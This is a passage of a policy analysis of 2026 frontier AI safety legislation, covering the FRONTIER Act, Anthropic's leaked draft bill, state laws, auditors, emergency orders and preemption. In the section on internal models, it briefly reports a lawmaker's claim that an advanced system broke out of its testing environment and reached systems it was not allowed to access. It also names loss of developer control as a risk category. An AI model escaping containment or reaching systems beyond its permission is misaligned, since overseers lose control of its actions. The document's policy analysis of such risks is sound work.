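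Some researchers would rather measure capability more directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would promise not to pass each limit until it got better at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. But it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and Kaplan wrote that a complete system would have to make up for several such drawbacks. The proposed limits would be voluntary, and no legislature has used loss to decide whom a law covers.

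### Cost, revenue and research spending

A cost trigger, such as $100 million for a training run, limits a law to developers who can afford to write a safety plan, but it works badly when a capable model is cheap to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million to train, though the earlier research seems to have cost far more. New York legislators responded with a $5 million trigger for distilled models. CSIS points out that a developer could have avoided this trigger by making a small, powerful model without distillation. The final RAISE Act omits it.

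A pending Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer also spent more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous year. The second threshold is meant to count the research behind a cheap model as well as the cost of the model itself. This partly answers Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, though the bill would not cover a small model from a small company.

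Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities or investors. It also tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance staff. California legislators raised the threshold for a "large" developer while narrowing SB 53 to meet opposition, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. But a company can build a dangerous model years before it has revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties.

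This is one reason to base coverage on spending instead. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, gives another in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), where he says that tying coverage to large research investments keeps startups out of the bill. The bill adds up a company's figures with those of its affiliates over the previous 36 months and sorts developers into three tiers.

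| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

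Development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. It counts whether the company books it as a current expense or a long-term investment, so a company can't exclude spending by reclassifying it. Money spent on safety testing also counts, which brings a company closer to the higher tier.

The spending test narrows the bill more than it broadens it. A company must pass the compute threshold first, so one that spent $20 billion on many efficient models would not be covered if each stayed below 10^26 operations. Higher tiers also require revenue, so a laboratory with none stays in the lowest tier however much it spends, although $50 million over three years is a far easier test to meet than California's $500 million in one year.

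Other drafts put more weight on spending. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists $500 million a year in AI research spending as one of several alternative triggers, alongside compute, capital raised and staff numbers. SB 27, which California state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that this spending means compute and staff pay. The combination fits what Kaplan reported, because it identifies a company by its total research spending and needs only one fairly large model as confirmation. SB 27 would still not cover a newcomer with a small budget and one very efficient model.

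### How much harm counts

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all set the threshold at 50 people or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Early versions of some bills used 100 deaths. California reduced this to 50 in the final SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. The FRONTIER Act excludes the value of shares from property, so a stock market fall after an AI accident would not count.

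The harm must also happen in one of the ways a law lists. The FRONTIER Act lists a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. It excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere and from lawful activities of the federal government. The EU's code of practice has a longer list that includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, and developers may have to report an incident that kills one person.

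The American thresholds drew anger in October 2026, when Politico published the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the usual thresholds. Critics accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

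There are good reasons to want a lower threshold. A risk of 40 deaths is serious, and smaller accidents are often the best warning of larger ones. The "single incident" wording also leaves out harm that builds up across incidents. For example, a model could help thousands of people commit separate frauds that together cost far more than $1 billion, even if no single fraud reached that amount.

Supporters of the threshold can reply that it covers a foreseeable risk of mass harm, so a developer has to plan for that risk before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act also requires developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control over a model even if nobody was injured. Criminal law and product liability already deal with smaller harms, and a threshold of one death would bring many ordinary software accidents under rules meant for a handful of companies. It would also give officials more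 room to interpret the law broadly, which SB 1047's critics feared.

The objection is stronger for some uses of the number than for others. For a safety framework, the difference between 50 and 20 probably matters little. A model that could help someone kill 20 people with a pathogen could probably help kill 60, so the developer has to plan for that anyway. The exact figure matters more when an official must justify stopping a particular model, because the company can dispute every estimate. The figure doesn't explain why Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, since both use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The two differ in what the government must do before it can act. Neither the state definitions nor the federal one specifies how probable a "material" risk must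 be, and that omission may cause more argument than the casualty figure.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open models have asked for exemptions because they cannot recall downloaded copies. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open models. It lists the release of model weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which can require a new public report even when the model itself hasn't changed.

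In the United States, the compute threshold has had much the same effect as an exemption for open models. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, was trained with less than half the threshold amount of compute. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover a model of that size, so the dispute over where to set the threshold is also about whether to cover open models.

Supporters of open release faced a larger fight in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, partly out of concern about China. Nvidia organised an open letter against the limits. OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days of criticism, but Anthropic did not. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while seeking to outlaw everything that made such models useful. He also thought restrictions would do more damage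 to the wider AI industry than to Chinese rivals.

His argument is persuasive against a ban but less so against a duty to test a model before release and publish the results. A spending or revenue threshold can spare universities and small companies the cost of that duty without also exempting a large company that publishes its model's weights.

It is harder to decide who is responsible for a model after its release. Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original run and later changes when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" such a model with the required compute. A court could decide that the startup must have used that much compute itself, or that the inherited total is enough. The federal bill needs a minimum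 for fine-tuning, as SB 1047 had. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone as the new provider only if they have added more than a third of the original compute.

### Models used only inside a company

A model can be dangerous before customers see it. Someone might steal the weights, the model might escape a test environment, or the company might use it to speed up the development of its successor while few outsiders know how capable it has become. When Representative Erin Houchin helped introduce the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, she said an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was not supposed to access.

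Laws that apply only when a company sells or releases a model would miss much of the internal use of models. The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the European market, so the Act is harder to apply to models used purely for internal research. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement, with summaries normally due every three months, and it requires safety frameworks to cover the decision to use a model internally. Its incident reports and emergency orders can also cover internal models.

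The public would learn less about an internal model than about a released one. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to a third party, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The company's quarterly summaries go to the government in confidence. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and keeps details of unfinished systems from attackers, but independent researchers could not check the company's reasoning while the model was in use.

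SB 27 would regulate internal use much more directly. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, a very large developer could sell access to the model but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill would also limit the share of the company's compute that goes to such research. Lifland and colleagues support it because they think it could slow AI development and leave more time for safety work. They also advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. Mowshowitz endorsed it too, but wrote that he would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply such a bill badly or too aggressively.

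## Who checks the developer and who can stop a model

Once a law covers a developer, advocates ask what would happen if the company's safety work turned out to be poor. They want to know who evaluates the developer, and who approves and pays the evaluator; who decides to halt a model, and on what evidence; whether an agency can update the rules without a new law; and whether that agency has the staff and money to act. The answers depend on each other. Officials with the power to stop a model need staff who understand models to use that power well, and an evaluator's warning achieves little if nobody has to respond.

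Two federal texts from 2026 differ greatly on who checks the developer and who can stop a model. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworks the core of their Great American AI Act draft. Anthropic wrote the other text and shared it with a few congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the text's last edit to 29 September, and Politico published the text on 16 October. Safety advocates generally welcomed the FRONTIER Act, with reservations, and attacked Anthropic's text.

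### Two kinds of outside check

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A very large developer must also retain an "independent verification organization" (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two jobs to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge the argument.

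The IVO gets access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the changes it recommends. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is adequate. If the IVO learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report again within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

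The IVO has to decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of contributing to an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is

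0.001 × 10,000 = 10 lives.

If the same model's medical research was expected to save 100 lives, the benefits would outweigh the risk, and on a plain reading the developer would meet the standard. In practice, both figures would be guesses, and the developer would supply most of the evidence for them.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill leaves companies to do the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. He credited the sponsors with including a way to halt deployment after a model is released.

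Carson is mostly right about the release decision, because no outside body has to approve a model before release. But the company isn't the only judge, since the IVO does its own version of the analysis. The Act provides fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access or doesn't answer its report. No clause plainly fines a company that answers on time but refuses to make the recommended changes.

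In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had found the same gap in the Great American AI Act. A developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the advice. He thought the agency might be able to fill the gap by regulation, but he wanted Congress to grant an explicit enforcement power, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their authority broadly. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That could give the agency such a power, but the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, and a company's lawyers would argue that it applies only to IVOs.

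Employees may also know about a problem long before an auditor does. Bullock criticised the earlier draft because it protected only workers who reported a violation of federal law, and a company could create a serious danger without breaking any law. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. ARI's statement goes slightly too far in claiming that whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting, because the Act requires the Under Secretary to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public may report safety incidents. But an employee who used it could still lose their job.

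### Licensing and paying the evaluators

A developer would choose its own IVO. King considers this a strength, because evaluators would compete for business and nobody would hire one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. He also expects the market to attract former AI company engineers and people from the insurance industry. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under that proposal, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them.

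Bullock expects competition to have the opposite effect where the government does not set standards. Illinois will let companies pay their auditors and requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted auditing practice, so he thinks auditors will compete to cause their customers as little trouble as possible. He does not blame the act's drafters, because he doubts any state could run a technical auditing programme for companies based elsewhere.

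He made the same criticism of Anthropic's draft. Stanciuc reported that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own fitness, and that a lab could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that auditors would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The ban on result-based fees does not remove this incentive, because an auditor on a flat fee still wants next year's contract, and the company decides who gets it. The risk of losing its licence gives the auditor a strong reason to report problems in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

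It may be hard to carry out, though. Only about five companies are large enough to need an IVO, so few organisations may enter the market, and officials may hesitate to close one if its clients have nowhere else to go. The Act also makes licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims or their families would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take on the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt an evaluator. But with the immunity, the risk of losing its licence is almost the only thing that would deter an evaluator from being careless. King's case for the market therefore depends on a capable licensing office.

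### Updating the rules

The FRONTIER Act would give an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after it became law to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would require the official to review them every year. The Under Secretary would also write the rules for licensing evaluators, set minimum standards for their assessments and define which changes to a model are large enough to need a new public report.

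Bullock called this kind of authority "the good stuff" and used xAI to show why it matters. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI complies with a short document describing its practices in general terms. The state cannot realistically demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide, but a federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could send the document back.

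King likes the same provisions for a different reason. The Act contains few technical standards of its own, so Congress would not have to rewrite it whenever testing methods changed. He thinks the model may one day be the wrong thing to regulate, since much could depend on how customers adapt it.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, and the draft would displace some state laws that might otherwise have filled the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI said that a law that displaces state laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Hashim thought the rigidity was indefensible given Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors,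 might arrive within a year or so.

Rigid rules protect companies from a hostile regulator, who could otherwise use a vague power to set "minimum requirements" to target one developer. But the FRONTIER Act includes the ordinary protections against a bad rule. The Under Secretary must publish proposed rules, take comments and respond to them, and companies can challenge the final version in court. Methods for testing models change every few months, so a law whose standards can't be updated would soon require the wrong tests.

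### Staff and money

The FRONTIER Act gives nearly all of this work to an Under Secretary whose office it barely creates. A forum analysis published shortly after the bill was introduced pointed out that the Under Secretary appears in a single sentence of the definitions section, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. The Act does not set up a staff, provide special hiring powers or authorise any funding. It allows fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

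The earlier draft was much more generous. It would have moved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) out of its parent agency, made it the regulator and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The forum author doubted that CAISI was in good shape after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but thought a new office would be even less likely to meet the 180-day deadline. A new office would first need an Under Secretary, who would then have to recruit staff before anyone could draft the rules.

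The new office could still be funded without an authorisation, because Congress normally provides money through separate annual spending laws. Even the earlier draft's $100 million authorisation would have permitted spending without providing the money. King wants Congress to fund CAISI generously as a source of testing methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. That would help the new office judge evaluators, but the office would still need its own lawyers and engineers. The sponsors could easily restore the funding clause they wrote for the earlier draft.

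Delay would also postpone the main check, because a very large developer need not retain an IVO until a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first licence another six months, the requirement would begin about two years after the Act became law. Carson thought the market would take years to set up and noted that the limits on state laws would apply immediately.

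Bullock's main argument for a federal law was that the government needs time to build expertise. If AI became a serious national security problem within a few years, he expected that the federal government would have to do most of the regulating, and no agency could learn how in days or months. He therefore thought it should start with easier tasks such as audits. He admitted that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but he still thought the law worth passing so that the legal structure would be available if the administration changed its mind.

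Despite that argument, Bullock called the Great American AI Act "net-negative as written" because of its broad preemption of state laws, and he said Congress should not pass it. He supported a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. King reports that when the FRONTIER Act appeared, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The sponsors had narrowed the clause he disliked most and added a power to stop a model.

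### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as one that is present or impending. The order could cover training and use inside the company as well as public release. It could also be partial, such as barring certain users or requiring a particular safeguard. Unless the order exempted them, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by renaming a fine-tuned copy.

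The process begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step in an emergency. A company that receives an order on 1 March has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, at the latest. To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings by then. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings based on the facts at the time.

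Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison.

At the hearing, the Commerce Department must show that "adequate evidence" supports its order. The Act does not define the phrase, and the hearing officer works for the Secretary. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge asks whether officials considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, and may have to uphold an order despite disagreeing with it.

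The power has two practical weaknesses. Only IVOs have an explicit duty to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, and they work only for the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents to the Under Secretary, who has no stated duty to pass them on. The Secretary also doesn't have to act on a referral, however serious.

### The Anthropic draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft would give a judge the final decision on blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Rijo reports that a blocking order would last 45 days.

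| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of evaluators | Commerce licenses those that assess very large developers, and can revoke the licence | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment of evaluators | The developer hires the IVO; regulations must cover conflicts of interest and funding. Yearly auditors' fees may not depend on results | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
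| Rulemaking | Minimum requirements for frameworks, evaluators and assessments | No power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
| Blocking power | The Secretary of Commerce orders a halt for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | A federal court orders a halt for 45 days, if Commerce asks for one |
| Burden of proof | Commerce must show "adequate evidence" at its own hearing | Commerce must prove its case to the court |
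| Court deference | High: a judge can overturn a final order only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | None: the judge decides each question afresh |

Hashim thought poorly of the draft mainly because the evaluators were unlicensed and a blocking order would be hard to get. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, because the case would be about a catastrophe. Still, a company could argue that Congress had listed the factors it wanted considered and left that one out.

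Calvin also thought the draft would make it harder for any court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. It would also bar federal agencies other than Commerce from doing so. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the draft on federal agencies than this criticism suggests, because it makes its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

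Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft had good provisions on company security, and it addressed models escaping containment and the risks of automating AI research. These provisions would be worth copying into another bill. But containment rules need someone to enforce them, and the draft is weakest on enforcement.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the company's proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and answers a longer, later reply from Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said congressional staff had asked what Anthropic's published policy framework would look like as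 a bill. The draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because some of its ideas were too new to write as legal text.

He said the company wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thought this power was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised to revise the preemption language and make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators, which would answer part of Bullock's objection.

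Mowshowitz accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but he took the draft as evidence of what Anthropic would settle for, and he worried that the company was still offering it in late September. He also rejected the comparison with workplace safety, because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even under workplace safety law, the government can obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer.

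### The order against Fable 5

The government has already forced a frontier model offline once. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export control law to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explained in his article, first published by Lawfare, that in practice the ban forced the company to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Anthropic also took Mythos offline, and responded that governments should block a model only after a fair and transparent evaluation.

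A concern about the model's cyber capabilities, and one vulnerability in particular, prompted the order. People disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was. Bullock took no side on that but objected to the process. Officials seemed to have been surprised, and they improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI, on possibly doubtful legal grounds. The company had no hearing. The withdrawal was temporary, and by July Fable was being used to read the federal draft, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*.

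Anthropic already had reason to distrust the administration. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a "supply chain risk". The policy framework discussed in that article supported government power to block models in principle. Hashim thought the later draft clearly came from a company protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

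Supporters of a strong blocking power argue that delay is dangerous because a model can copy itself, leak or help with an attack within hours, and no later court order can reverse that. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that an evaluator picked by the lab may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so officials may never be able to prove much in advance. He thinks the Fable order showed that this power already exists in a terrible, improvised form, and that its first use permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. On this view, a formal procedure with a quick route to court would be better for everyone, including the companies.

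People who fear abuse can cite the same order. An administration that dislikes a company, or favours its competitor, could take the company's main product off the market for weeks by announcing a danger that outsiders cannot check. The threat of an order might be enough. Mowshowitz takes threats particularly seriously, and court review does little to stop them, because a company that gives in to a private warning doesn't go to court.

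The FRONTIER Act would have improved on what happened in June. The Secretary would have had to identify an imminent catastrophic risk, explain how the company could fix it if a fix was possible, and notify Congress within three days. The order could have been limited to the dangerous capability. The Secretary could not have issued a second provisional order on the same facts.

But the Act leaves room for abuse. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire after 45 days, the company would apparently never get a ruling on whether it was justified. A Secretary could thus keep a model off the market during a competitor's launch without ever having to defend the decision in court. The Act also requires the government to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

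The government could also get around the safeguards by describing another export order as a matter of foreign access to sensitive technology. It could then argue that the Act's ban on other methods did not apply, because the ban applies only when an official acts at least substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft might not have prevented the June order either. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the draft would make the new, supervised procedure hard to use while leaving the old one in place.

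Mowshowitz has the better argument about who should act first, since a mistaken suspension costs money and disrupts customers, whereas a mistaken delay could kill people. But that doesn't justify 45 days without review by a judge. The workplace safety law that Cimino compared to his own proposal limits a restraining order issued without notice to five days. Congress could take an approach found in neither text, letting the Secretary stop a model immediately but requiring a court hearing within a week or two. The court would give the Secretary some deference on technical questions, but none on whether the Secretary had followed the procedure.

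### A duty of care

Congress could also put a general duty of care on developers, as California's SB 1047 would have done by requiring reasonable care. Such a duty needs less rulemaking than a licensing system because the standard can change as good practice changes. An agency's small size is also less of a problem if other people can sue.

The weakness of a duty of care is that courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the company can pay. For the duty to stop a model before it does harm, a bill would have to say who can ask a court for an order and how that person would learn of the danger. SB 1047 gave the state attorney general the power to seek an order and relied on published safety plans, auditors and employees protected as whistleblowers to reveal the danger.

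## Preemption, and the choice between a weak law and none

An advocate who has found a bill's gaps still has to decide whether to support it. Some favor a modest law because it gets companies used to reporting and officials used to reading the reports, and legislators can strengthen it later. Others expect a modest law to settle the matter for years, because legislators will think they have dealt with AI and move on.

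The case for the modest law depends on legislators returning to it, as California's have. On 7 December 2026, fourteen months after SB 53 became law, members introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz thinks brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been, and SB 13, which he believes would build on AB 1. They also introduced SB 27 and an outright moratorium, SB 11. In September, Governor Newsom had ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

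Building up a law this way is slow. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January, and anything faster needs a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers. Someone who expects AI systems to be designing their successors within a year can hope for at most one more step before then.

The opposing case holds only if political attention is scarce and a stronger law was within reach. Hashim made this argument about Anthropic's leaked draft, which he feared could "slam" shut a policy window that felt wide open. New York offers some evidence for it. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California then enacted SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,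 2025) reports that SB 53 had lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had her state's bill rewritten to resemble California's, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. California's law had the opposite effect in Illinois, where legislators used it as a model and added a yearly audit.

State legislatures return to a subject often enough to correct a weak law. Congress seldom does, so a weak federal law is likelier to last. It may also displace the state laws, and some invented numbers show how much difference that makes. Suppose an advocate values a strong federal law at 10, a weak one at 1 and no federal law at 0, and sees a 30% chance of eventually getting the strong law if the weak one fails. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the weak law passes and has a chance p of giving way to the strong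 one, supporting it is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p,

which is better than waiting if p is above 22%. The advocate can therefore accept some loss of momentum. Now suppose the weak law also displaces state laws worth 2, so that its own value falls to −1. Supporting it is worth

(1 − p) × (−1) + p × 10 = 11p − 1,

which is better than waiting only if p is above 36%. The advocate now has to believe that passing the weak law makes the strong one more likely. This is why people who backed SB 53 could consistently oppose a federal bill with stricter duties than SB 53's.

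### From a moratorium to a federal floor

The case for preemption is respectable. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, and the rules might conflict. CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal framework that replaces them and reduces compliance costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said in an October 2025 statement that a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws. State rules on frontier safety still differ little, since the three state acts share their thresholds and most of their duties, but the differences will grow if California passes bills as ambitious as SB 27.

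The first serious attempt at preemption was a provision in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years and offered them nothing in return. Semafor reported that Amodei called this "far too blunt" and asked for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

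That vote is strong evidence that preemption alone was unpopular, but weak evidence of how senators would vote on preemption as part of a bargain. Many of them cared most about child safety or about protecting musicians from imitation, and a bill could exempt state laws on those subjects. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, Congress was negotiating a deal that would trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation.

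President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 after another attempt at preemption failed, this time through the annual defence bill. The order pressured states by telling a Justice Department task force to sue them, for example on the ground that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, and by threatening to withhold some broadband funding. It also asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and for the states' own purchases of AI. Moses names California's laws among the task force's targets and expects federal resistance to any binding safety standard the state adopts.

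The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 combined substantial federal rules with preemption that would have frozen state laws for three years. The end date is a real concession, because the states would get their powers back unless Congress acted, and that gives Congress a reason to return to the subject. It matters much less to people who expect the most dangerous developments within those three years. Bullock opposed the draft because its preemption was so broad.

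In the FRONTIER Act, the same sponsors narrowed the clause and left state child safety and consumer protection laws alone, but they also dropped the end date. The states would lose their powers over frontier safety immediately, and wouldn't regain them unless Congress changed the law, while the licensed evaluators might not start work for about two years. Bullock still praised the bill very highly. The narrower scope and the new power to stop a model evidently mattered more to him than the missing end date.

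Anthropic's position changed several times in the same year. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk. Its policy framework called for "surgical" preemption, but the text it then gave to congressional offices would have preempted state law much more broadly. Mowshowitz called that text stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he doubted it would be better than no bill, because it would have displaced so many state rules.

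In late November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five elements for frontier AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. He wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with an AI statute should not protect a company from ordinary negligence lawsuits. The essay offers principles without legal text, and because of the qualifiers "primarily" and "most areas," a bill's drafters would still have to decide where states could not go further.

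| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year bar on enforcing most state AI laws | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding threats; no state law repealed | None, but a request for legislation |
| Great American AI Act draft | Broad preemption for three years | Transparency and audits, with a funded regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Narrower preemption with no end date | Audits, licensed evaluators and emergency orders |
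| Anthropic's draft | Broad preemption, which the company promised to revise | Registered evaluators; a court may block a model |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | States may go further in most areas | The five elements of his essay |

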